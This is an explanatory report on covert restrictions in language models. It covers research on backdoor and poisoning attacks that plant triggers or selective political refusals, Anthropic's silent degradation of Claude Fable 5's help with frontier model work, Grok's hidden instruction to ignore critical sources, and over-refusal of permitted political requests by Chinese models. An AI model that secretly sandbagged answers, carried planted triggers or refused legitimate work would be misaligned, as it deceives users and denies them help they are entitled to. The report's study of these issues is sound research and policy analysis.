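Fine-tuning data is fairly small, so a few hundred bad examples can be a noticeable share of it. Pre-training data is far larger, but in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker needs only a nearly constant number of documents to poison it. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

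With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. It worked on the largest models even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

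Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with harmful requests. They did not test refusals of a topic, so their work does not show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot refuse to discuss one. They also did not test whether more complex behaviours need more documents, or whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In their German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

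A topic also differs from a trigger phrase, which is always the same string of characters and which clean text doesn't teach the model to treat normally. People can ask about a strike in countless ways, and every honest account of it in the training data counteracts the poisoned data. Al Mamun and colleagues found that broad subjects need more poisoned data than narrow ones, which is consistent with this, but they varied the percentage of poisoned data and didn't test whether the absolute number of poisoned examples matters.

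### From harmful requests to politics and commerce

Much of the research on editing refusals uses requests about crime, hate speech and sexual content, and its results may not apply to other subjects because developers have already trained models to refuse many of these requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42.2% of the crime prompts before Kasliwal and colleagues edited it, so their edit strengthened an existing tendency. A model that normally answers questions about a political party or a company has no existing tendency to refuse them.

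The edit might also work poorly on politics, as it did on health and legal advice, because acceptable and unacceptable requests often look alike in these everyday subjects. Its effect probably depends more on how clearly the model distinguishes a subject than on how often the model already refuses it. The model initially refused only 8.4% of sexual prompts, compared with 12.2% of health prompts, but the edit raised refusals more for sexual prompts than for health prompts.

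For political topics, the best evidence comes from Al Mamun and colleagues, who trained on the topic itself rather than relying on what the model already treated as harmful. Their results leave little doubt that fine-tuning can produce a selective political refusal, at least in models of the size they tested. Those models were fairly old and small for 2025, but a developer with full control over a larger one could probably do the same without much difficulty.

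The evidence on commercial topics is thinner and mostly concerns promotion. Shu and colleagues also trained models to mention McDonald's in their answers, and *PoisonBench* (2024) tests attacks that make a model mention a chosen name more often, for political or commercial propaganda. These experiments show that poisoning can make a model mention a brand, but making it ignore a competitor or play down a product's faults is a different task. The CV experiment comes closest to that, since it disadvantaged people from one named institution. Kasliwal and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for subtler behaviour, such as deliberately poor answers.

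### How weight edits compare with run-time steering

The choice between changing the weights and steering the activations affects who receives the restriction and how an auditor could find it:

| | Run-time steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until the operator removes the hook | Until someone retrains or replaces the weights |
| What happens when others copy the model | The restriction stays behind | The restriction goes with the copy |
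| Whether it can vary by user | Yes, from one request to the next | Only if the operator runs more than one version |
| What an auditor needs to inspect | The operator's software or live activations | The checkpoint or adapter, and ideally an unedited version |

A weight edit lasts longer, but fine-tuning can weaken it. Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes, its refusal rate on questions about the Democratic Party had fallen far below the original, to 26%. A company that adapted such a model for its own use might therefore unknowingly pass on a weaker and more erratic form of the restriction.

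They found the same with ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot, which they built on a poisoned model and fine-tuned on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. When only 1% of the data in the earlier stage was poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of medical questions from patients listed as South Asian, but few of the same questions from patients of other ethnicities.

Edits spread easily through adapters, which are small, need little compute to train and are simple to share on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers look for add-ons that suit their products. A developer who downloads one may know what its author advertised but not which examples it was trained on. A popular adapter can therefore carry a refusal into products whose developers don't know its author.

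The same copying helps auditors. They can run a downloaded checkpoint on their own computers as often as they like, and the operator can't see their questions or change the model partway through. If they also have the unedited version, they can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed. But if the developer built in the restriction before the first release, the unedited version may not be public. If the developer never releases the weights, outsiders can examine a weight edit only through the model's answers, as they would a hook.

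## Claude Fable 5 and the safeguards users could not see

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a commercial model that, without telling users, gave deliberately weaker help with developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. Outsiders know about this because Anthropic disclosed it. The methods it named included steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which the two previous sections described. A day after the launch, following an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

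### Visible and silent safeguards in one product

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In its launch post, Anthropic said that classifiers would detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one). When a classifier detects such a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic tuned these classifiers cautiously and admitted that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. On average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

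Anthropic left a fourth restricted subject out of the post but described it in section 1.5 of the system card, the document that reports its tests of the model. Anthropic has since rewritten that section, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. Its examples of the restricted work were building pre-training pipelines, building infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".

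| | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier language-model development |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, with reduced effectiveness |
| What the user sees | A notice every time | An ordinary-looking answer |
| Where Anthropic explained it at launch | Launch post and system card | System card |
| Anthropic's estimate of its reach | Fewer than 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations |

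Anyone can count visible fallbacks. Anthropic reported that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, the version without the relevant safeguards. The fallbacks offer an obvious explanation for the gap, which readers would have lacked if a silent safeguard had lowered the score.

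If "traffic" means requests, 0.03% is three in every 10,000. The share could have been far higher for the targeted organisations. The safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of the total, or 1% if they sent 3% of the total. Anthropic's figure was also a forecast that outsiders had no practical way to check. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must be much higher, but the people making them couldn't check it either.

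### Which method Anthropic used

It is not publicly clear which of the three methods Anthropic used, because "methods such as" could mean one of them, several, or something else.

Later in the revised card, Anthropic confirmed that the safeguards it launched "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". This sounds most like steering, but it could also describe rewriting a prompt or attaching a fine-tuned adapter for a single request. The phrase suggests that Anthropic changed the model's behaviour only for flagged requests, which fits the company's statement that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights.

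According to the same section, early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and Anthropic saw signs of what it calls apparent distress. The company was considering the model's welfare, so it tracked these signs in the model's behaviour and activations. The version it launched did not increase them. Users might have noticed the repeated failures, so fixing them probably also made the restriction harder to spot.

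Anthropic did not say in the original passage how much worse the answers would be. It wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that the interventions should barely affect anything except the model's effectiveness at developing frontier models. A user might have received a slower program, a less useful plan or an explanation that left out the best option. All of these would be soft suppression, but it is unknown which of them Fable 5 produced.

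### The reversal

The backlash began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traced it to the paragraph in the system card. The critics Goldman quoted objected to the policy and did not report seeing the model give a weakened answer. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports instead that researchers noticed the behaviour and that the documentation did not mention it. The second claim is wrong, since the system card contained the paragraph from the start.

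On Wednesday 10 June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was changing the safeguards "to make them visible". Maxwell Zeff reported the reversal in Wired, and *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the apology Anthropic gave the magazine: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic posted a longer explanation on its developer account, and on 11 June it rewrote section 1.5 of the card and listed the changes at the front.

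Under the new policy, a request that the classifier flags in Anthropic's apps goes to an Opus model, and users see which model answered. The API instead returns a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has chosen automatic fallback. Anthropic's technical documentation now lists "frontier_llm" as a refusal category.

Anthropic therefore stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop the category. As of September 2026, Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 still listed the classifier. Another Anthropic help page names the same classifier for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the restriction also applies to other models.

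### Why Anthropic restricted this work

Anthropic worried that Claude would help other developers build similarly risky systems faster and with weaker safeguards, although it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. But terms do little to stop the companies most willing to break them, while a technical restriction does not rely on their honesty. According to thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom contracts and account bans are almost useless.

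Thezvi also sees some tension between this concern and Anthropic's tests. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research and not close to replacing its senior researchers. Both positions can be true, because a tool can save engineers a lot of time without being able to replace them. But the case for the restriction then depends on how much time the model saves, which is harder to establish than whether it can replace someone.

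### Why it did so silently

Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because people can probe visible ones. Users learn from each notice something about which requests the classifier flags, and a patient user can use this to get around it. To allow for this, the provider has to restrict a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. If a restricted answer looks like any other, each attempt reveals much less, so the provider can restrict a narrower range. Anthropic said this let it release the model quickly with very few false positives, and warned that visible safeguards would produce more.

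The argument is reasonable but limited. Thezvi, who strongly opposed the policy, accepted that silence was the most user-friendly option judging only by the model's outputs.

But the same argument would apply at least as strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic chose visible notices. The difference is probably a matter of time. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to get right. It had already been running classifiers on its models for some time, and its launch post described the new ones for Fable 5 as an extension of that work. Anthropic seems to have kept the safeguard for frontier development silent so that it could launch before a robust classifier for that area was ready.

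It is also unclear how well hiding the safeguards would have worked against the intended targets. A large rival laboratory can measure how fast the code it receives runs and compare it with its own engineers' work, which a graduate student often can't do. But a laboratory that had never seen Fable 5's best work on these tasks might assume a weakened answer was the best the model could do.

Anthropic has since found another way to discourage probing. According to its help page, it tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards by charging for some requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before Claude responds. This makes large-scale probing more expensive, but the charges also fall on people whose harmless requests the classifiers block by mistake.

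### Objections to the secrecy

Users can report that a classifier wrongly flagged their request only if they know a safeguard affected them, for example because they saw a notice. Anthropic asked users to report such mistakes through feedback buttons and an appeal form, and said that the reports help it tune the classifiers. It has already narrowed one visible safeguard, Fable 5's biology restrictions, and said in a later announcement that users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions.

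Anthropic could have looked for mistakes itself, because it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. But an employee who reads a request for help with a training pipeline may not be able to tell whether it came from a competitor or a student writing a thesis.

Secrecy would also have made it easier to widen the restriction unnoticed. If Anthropic had extended it from frontier models to all model training, users might have noticed that Fable 5 had become worse at some tasks, but they would have had trouble telling a new restriction from an ordinary decline in quality. With visible notices, they could see new kinds of requests being blocked and compare examples.

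A hidden restriction may also lead users it never affects to stop trusting the model. Suppose that 10% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons, and that every silently restricted answer is poor as well. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, it explains only about 3 in every 1,000 poor answers, so most users who suspected sabotage would be wrong. At an organisation where it affects 30% of requests, it would explain about four in five. Users can't tell which of these situations they are in, so they can't rule out the safeguard when they get a poor answer.

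This is thezvi's main argument against the policy. In thezvi's view, an open restriction would be less disruptive even if it triggered ten times as often, because users would know when it applied and would still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

AI safety researchers had particular reason to worry because they also train and modify models, and a classifier may have trouble separating their work from frontier development. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open-weight models, wrote that it was impossible to trust the best model in the world for that work. Researchers who stopped using Fable 5 for this reason would lose its help even if the classifier would never have flagged them. The visible fallback removes the doubt, but safety researchers whose requests the classifier flags still get a weaker model.

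### Objections about market power

Several critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Goldman that Anthropic was letting itself use the top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that the frontier would still advance and power would become less equal. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that laboratories use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

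Lambert suspected the same motive and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI development, as it had for biology, if it considered the two equally dangerous. Anthropic's explanation about time is a possible answer, but the company gave it only after the criticism. Lambert later credited Anthropic for changing course quickly but said this did not fully restore trust.

Thezvi defends the restriction on business grounds as well as safety grounds, arguing that a company can reasonably refuse to help its competitors and that customers who disliked Fable 5's limits could keep using Opus 4.8. This defence works better for the visible version of the restriction, because a customer who sees a notice can take the work to another provider. A customer who receives a silently weakened answer pays for Fable 5, at $50 per million output tokens, without getting its full ability.

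### The rule against deceptive sandbagging

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The constitution requires Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it falls short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The research organisation Forethought quotes this passage in *Notes on Inference Integrity* and considers it plausible that the silent safeguard went against this commitment.

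Whether the safeguard broke the constitution's rule against secretly giving weaker help depends partly on the method. If Anthropic had instructed Claude to give weaker help and not mention it, Claude would have been doing what the constitution forbids. If Anthropic had used a steering vector to reduce Claude's ability, Claude might have been giving the best answer it still could, and only Anthropic would have been deceiving the user. The user would get the same poor answer either way, so a rule that covers only the model's conduct gives users little protection from the company that runs the model.

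The silent safeguard was similarly in tension with Anthropic's risk assessment. In the system card, Anthropic considers the danger that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developer did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. By design, the safeguard produced a milder version of that outcome. When Anthropic replaced the safeguard, it also deleted from this part of the card a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier safeguards.

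### Grok's hidden instruction

In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives its model, and xAI had hidden this one from users. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed it.

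Users could find this instruction because Grok could repeat it. A steering vector or an adapter contains no text to repeat, so users would probably have had a harder time finding one if Anthropic had used it and said nothing. They might have suspected that Fable 5 was worse at building training pipelines than at other programming, but they would have had to rule out that the task was simply harder.

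Anthropic's disclosure gave the public information it might not have had otherwise, but it also brought the company days of criticism that a less open competitor would have avoided. If providers respond by disclosing less, later restrictions could be harder to find. A disclosure requirement would reduce the incentive to withhold information, since honest companies would no longer be the only ones to face criticism.

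### Pledges and system specifications

Forethought is more concerned about what other companies could do with the same techniques. A classifier could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or make an impartial one favour one government. The operator could apply such a change to one political party's supporters or to a single person, and withdraw it quickly. Governments that have pressed social networks to hide or promote certain speech could press AI companies to do the same with their models' answers.

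Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter a model's answers under certain conditions while it runs. Employees who discovered a violation would then have a clear reason to report it publicly. Because Anthropic had technically disclosed its safeguard, Forethought adds that companies should disclose such interventions prominently, not in a little-known section of a model's documentation.

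Such a pledge would need careful wording. Grok's instruction was part of its general system prompt, so xAI could have argued that it did not apply "conditionally". A pledge could also cover too much. For example, a provider might quietly add a reminder to respond gently when a user seems distressed. This changes the answer, but few people would call it sabotage. Thezvi points out that every AI company already inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, and that companies often don't know everything their training has inhibited. A pledge can therefore cover only the interventions a company knows about.

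Forethought also proposes a "system spec". Several companies publish a model spec, a document like Claude's constitution that sets out how a model should behave. A system spec would cover everything that shapes the answer, including the classifiers, hidden instructions and steering software around the model. A company could write a separate document or declare that its existing one applies to the whole system. If Anthropic had done this, the rule against deceptive sandbagging would have applied to Fable 5's safeguards whichever method Anthropic used. A system spec could also have covered Grok's instruction if it had required the system to treat sources fairly.

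Both proposals depend on companies keeping their word. Forethought describes them as rather weak protection and wants outside organisations to verify them eventually. Anthropic has continued to promise notices for its visible safeguards. When it brought Fable 5 back after a suspension, it introduced a new cybersecurity classifier and said that users would learn when the classifier blocked a request. Users can check this promise whenever a notice appears, but the notices can't rule out a separate, silent intervention. Only repeated inspections of Anthropic's own systems could do that.

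## Political censorship in Chinese-developed models

Anthropic itself chose the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, whereas Chinese companies restrict political subjects under published government rules, which set a target for how often a model should refuse. Researchers have found that Chinese-developed models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than models from elsewhere do. The reason a particular model refuses a particular question is harder to establish.

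### What the rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites official figures showing that 238 services completed this process in 2024.

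A national standard describes how to test a service. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it.

The standard calls for two banks of at least 500 questions each, with updates at least once a month. One contains questions that a model should refuse, covering 17 risks that range from inciting subversion to age discrimination. The other contains questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Testers draw a random sample from each bank:

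| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |
| Questions designed to reveal 31 kinds of risky content | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |

A model that refused every question about China would fail the standard, which requires it to answer most questions about the political system while avoiding content that harms "the national image". A model can meet both requirements by giving answers the government would accept, so the standard may encourage soft suppression as well as refusals.

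The two refusal thresholds appear in an appendix of reference methods. The main text only requires services to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal and "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. In a note to their English translation, staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements when its AI companies compete so fiercely.

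The standard also requires companies to filter all their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. They must check users' inputs with tools such as classifiers and keyword lists, and the appendix recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. A Chinese model may therefore have restrictions in its data, its weights and the software around it.

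There is some public evidence of enforcement. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report on its campaign from April to July 2025. According to the CAC, the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content, and Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources.

### Refusals, short answers and wrong answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them about protests, dissidents and other subjects the government is known to have censored. They put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

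The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. The differences in accuracy were less consistent. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they missed the key facts, compared with about 8% for Baichuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the foreign models. In one case, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

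Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more because they learned from different text or serve a different market. The models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese-language training text were the main cause, the difference between languages should have been large. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that people in China can discuss publicly. This would be surprising if the Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious about everything.

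The timing is also weak evidence that regulation had an effect. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version predated the 2023 Measures. But ChatGLM came out of academic research, which could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu state that their study doesn't show that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025.

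### Changing only the country

Liu and colleagues tested newer models. In the experiment described earlier, they compared each model's responses to the same request set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. They wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as pension reform and rules for online speech. Half asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and half asked for help writing an essay or opinion piece alone. In each half, the user supported the government's policy in half the requests and opposed it in the rest.

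Each model received 72 requests for each setting. In English, the four Chinese-developed models refused as follows:

| Model (developer) | Set in China | Set abroad | Difference in points | Effect of organising rather than writing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | +38 | +49 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 90.3% | 11.1% | +79 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | +58 | +42 |
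| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 84.7% | 11.1% | +74 | +19 |

Kimi gave a user a practical plan for organising a lawful petition in Canada, but recommended official channels instead when the request involved Chinese cities. Doubao has the smallest gap between the Chinese and foreign settings because it also refused most of the foreign requests, so its 98.6% partly reflects a general reluctance to help with political activity.

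Two AI models sorted the answers, and their labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it only redirected the user or answered a safer question, so some of these "refusals" are soft suppression.

Comparing companies gave a much less clear result. Liu and colleagues also asked for help with abuses such as election manipulation and press censorship, which many people would want a model to refuse. Chinese models refused 88.8% of these requests and American ones 64.7%, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max refused the same share, 87.9%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 20.7%, pulled the American average down. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 points larger for political abuses than for other harmful requests, but with four models on each side this could easily be chance. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the gap was 0.9 points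 smaller for political abuses. A high refusal rate on political requests is therefore weak evidence of political censorship unless there is a closely matched control.

### Organising and criticising

The Chinese-developed models refused requests to organise more often than requests to write, even when the user supported the government. These rates are averages over all four models and all three settings:

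| | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposing the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by 27 points on average, while asking for help opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused requests to organise in support of the government more often than requests to write against it. This agrees with the theory of the political scientists King, Pan and Roberts that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

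Liu and colleagues included non-political events, such as a charity book drive, to test whether the models refuse more often when asked to coordinate any crowd. Organising raised refusals by only 8 points for these events. However, this control had only 12 requests per model, and the difference between political and non-political organising could be due to chance under the researchers' strictest test, which accounts for having only four models.

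DeepSeek was the exception, refusing organising and writing requests at about the same rate, with a difference of −2 points. It refused 65 of the 72 requests about China, so the type of activity could make little further difference. Even if all seven requests it answered were for writing in support of the government, it must have refused at least 11 of the 18 requests of that kind. Its restriction therefore looks more like a rule against Chinese politics than one against collective action.

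### Refusing and leaving things out

Liu and colleagues' results so far came from requests in English. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had a similar effect, but the gap between requests about China and those about foreign countries fell from 62 points to 18. This was partly because the models more often gave heavily qualified answers with only some of the help requested. These made up about 2% of political answers in English and 23% in Chinese. When the researchers counted them as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rose to 32 points. These results are preliminary because the team had not yet settled disagreements between its two AI coders. Even so, an auditor who counted only refusals would underestimate the suppression in Chinese.

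*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger contrast in DeepSeek. Only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics produced an error message or an empty answer, but the final answers often differed in meaning from what the researchers expected. They also differed from the reasoning that DeepSeek writes before answering, especially for prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilisation. This count can't be compared directly with Pan and Xu's 36% for DeepSeek, which includes written refusals.

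Noels and colleagues looked for both refusals and omissions in models from several countries. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages and analysed about 156,000 answers, of which only 3.3% were refusals. To find omissions, they had another AI model check whether each answer mentioned that a person had advanced or harmed human rights, contributed to UN development goals or faced accusations of crimes such as genocide. An answer about Stalin that left out the accusations of genocide could count as soft censorship if most other models mentioned them.

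Models tended either to refuse or to omit information, and few did both often, so ranking them by refusals alone would make some look more open than they are. Noels and colleagues found suppression in models from every region, mostly aimed at the provider's domestic audience. For example, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian.

Google's Gemini refused more often with its default safety filters than with most of them turned off. The researchers used a different version of Gemini in each condition, so the filters may not explain the whole difference. Still, Google's filters show that a company can suppress political answers without pressure from an authoritarian government, perhaps to avoid controversy or errors about living politicians.

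### Where the suppression sits

Some of the clearest evidence about filters came unexpectedly from a test of how well models read company reports. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gave 20 models extracts from companies' annual reports and asked about revenue, cash flow and similar matters. Of 23,736 attempts to answer by eight models from Chinese providers, 18 (0.08%) ended in refusal. The other models had no refusals.

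Three DeepSeek models accounted for 15 of the 18 refusals. Each refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Zhipu's GLM 5 refused the other three questions. Two were about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong, and one was about a Thai energy company and had no obvious trigger.

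Results can depend heavily on how a model is accessed, as with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's own API rejected 20 questions as "high risk". Spörer then sent identical requests through an intermediary company and received answers to all 20. The model's weights evidently allowed answers, so the block probably came from a filter on Moonshot's API. Six of the 20 questions concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Spörer reached three other Chinese models only through intermediaries, so the absence of refusals from them is little evidence of how their makers' own services behave.

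The questions were harmless, so these refusals came from a word or passage in the supplied text. Pan and Xu found a similar case when DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong. A tourist would be unlikely to think of a political cause.

Filters probably also contribute to Liu and colleagues' figures, because the researchers counted blocks by Alibaba's content-review system as refusals by Qwen. When they asked Doubao only to classify whether requests involved organising, it refused 61 of the 72 times the request was about organising in China. Its refusals used a stock phrase that could come from a filter or from fine-tuning.

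The evidence for restrictions in the weights is weaker. Two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, together refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of requests about foreign countries. Because Llama is American, Chinese tuning alone can't explain the gap.

### Inferring intent from refusals

Even a clear political pattern doesn't show that a developer intended it, because other sources, such as state media in the training text, can influence a model. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text. They found that 1.64% of its documents, or more than 3.1 million, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to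 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2 13B further on such articles. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, later found a similar slant in commercial models. Every current model he tested, including some from companies outside China, gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

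State media explains favourable answers better than refusals, because a model can learn what to say about a government from news articles, but they contain few examples of declining to help. If Chinese-language training text were the main cause, the gap between Chinese and foreign settings should also be larger in Chinese, but Liu and colleagues found a larger gap in English. Training data is also not fully separate from regulation, since the national standard requires companies to filter it.

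General caution is another possible explanation. American models also refused more requests about China, perhaps because organising a protest there could put the user in danger. The published rates imply that the American models refused about 45% of requests to organise in China, but at most 2 of 144 requests that involved only writing. The Chinese-developed models must have refused at least 104 of the same 144, or 72%. At least 32 of these refused requests came from users who supported the government, who would presumably be in little danger. Concern for the user may therefore explain much of the American pattern, but it does not explain the Chinese pattern well.

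An inability to tell political writing from organising doesn't explain the refusals either. When Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi to classify the requests, the models correctly recognised 95.2% of the political writing requests as not involving organising, but they still refused many of these harmless requests.

Because these experiments compare each model with itself, they can separate the effects of the country, the activity and the user's political position from the model's overall tendency to refuse. But they record only answers, so they can't show whether a refusal comes from fine-tuning, training data or a filter, or whether the developer was following an order.

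Deliberate restrictions may also go further than the government wants. A company risks punishment if its model says something forbidden, while an unnecessary refusal usually does it little harm, so it may also block permitted topics close to the forbidden one. Liu and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the refusals of mild criticism, but they can't distinguish it from safety training that generalised too broadly. The rules and the CAC's own reports leave little doubt that Chinese companies restrict political answers on purpose, but they don't show that any particular refusal was intended. A refusal to help someone write in favour of a government policy may well be a mistake.

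## How researchers detect silent blocking on the internet

Internet censorship can be similarly hard to detect, because a user who can't load a website usually can't tell whether a censor blocked it or something broke. Over about two decades, researchers have developed tests that can often distinguish the two and sometimes show where on the network the blocking happens.

Internet providers in some countries, including Indonesia, Italy and Russia, show users a block page stating that the site is off limits and often citing a law. According to OONI, the Open Observatory of Network Interference, this is the only form of internet censorship that clearly notifies users. With other methods, the page never finishes loading, or the user sees an error message about a missing site or a reset connection. A weak signal or an overloaded server can have much the same effect, so these blocks are covert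 unless someone announces them.

### Comparing two attempts to open the same site

OONI relies on volunteers, who run its free software on their own devices. Its web connectivity test tries to open a site from the volunteer's network and from a control network without censorship, then compares the results. Opening a site takes four stages, and a censor can interfere with any of them:

| Stage | What normally happens | Possible sign of blocking | Possible innocent cause |
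|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | The computer looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book | A false address, or a reply that the site does not exist | The site uses different servers in different countries |
| TCP | The computer connects to that address | The attempt times out | The network or server is unreliable |
| TLS | The two computers set up encryption, and the user's computer sends the site's name unencrypted | The connection resets or goes silent just after the name | The network or server is unreliable |
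| HTTP | The computer requests the page and the server sends it | A block page, a different page or no data | The site shows different pages in different countries |

When only the volunteer's attempt fails, the stage where it fails suggests how the blocking works. In February 2023, a volunteer in Pakistan tested the site of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The volunteer's computer found the right address and connected to it, but the connection reset as soon as the computer sent the site's name. This suggests that equipment on the network read the name and broke the connection. In Myanmar in February 2021, computers found the right addresses for Facebook but could not connect to them, which suggests that internet providers had blocked those addresses.

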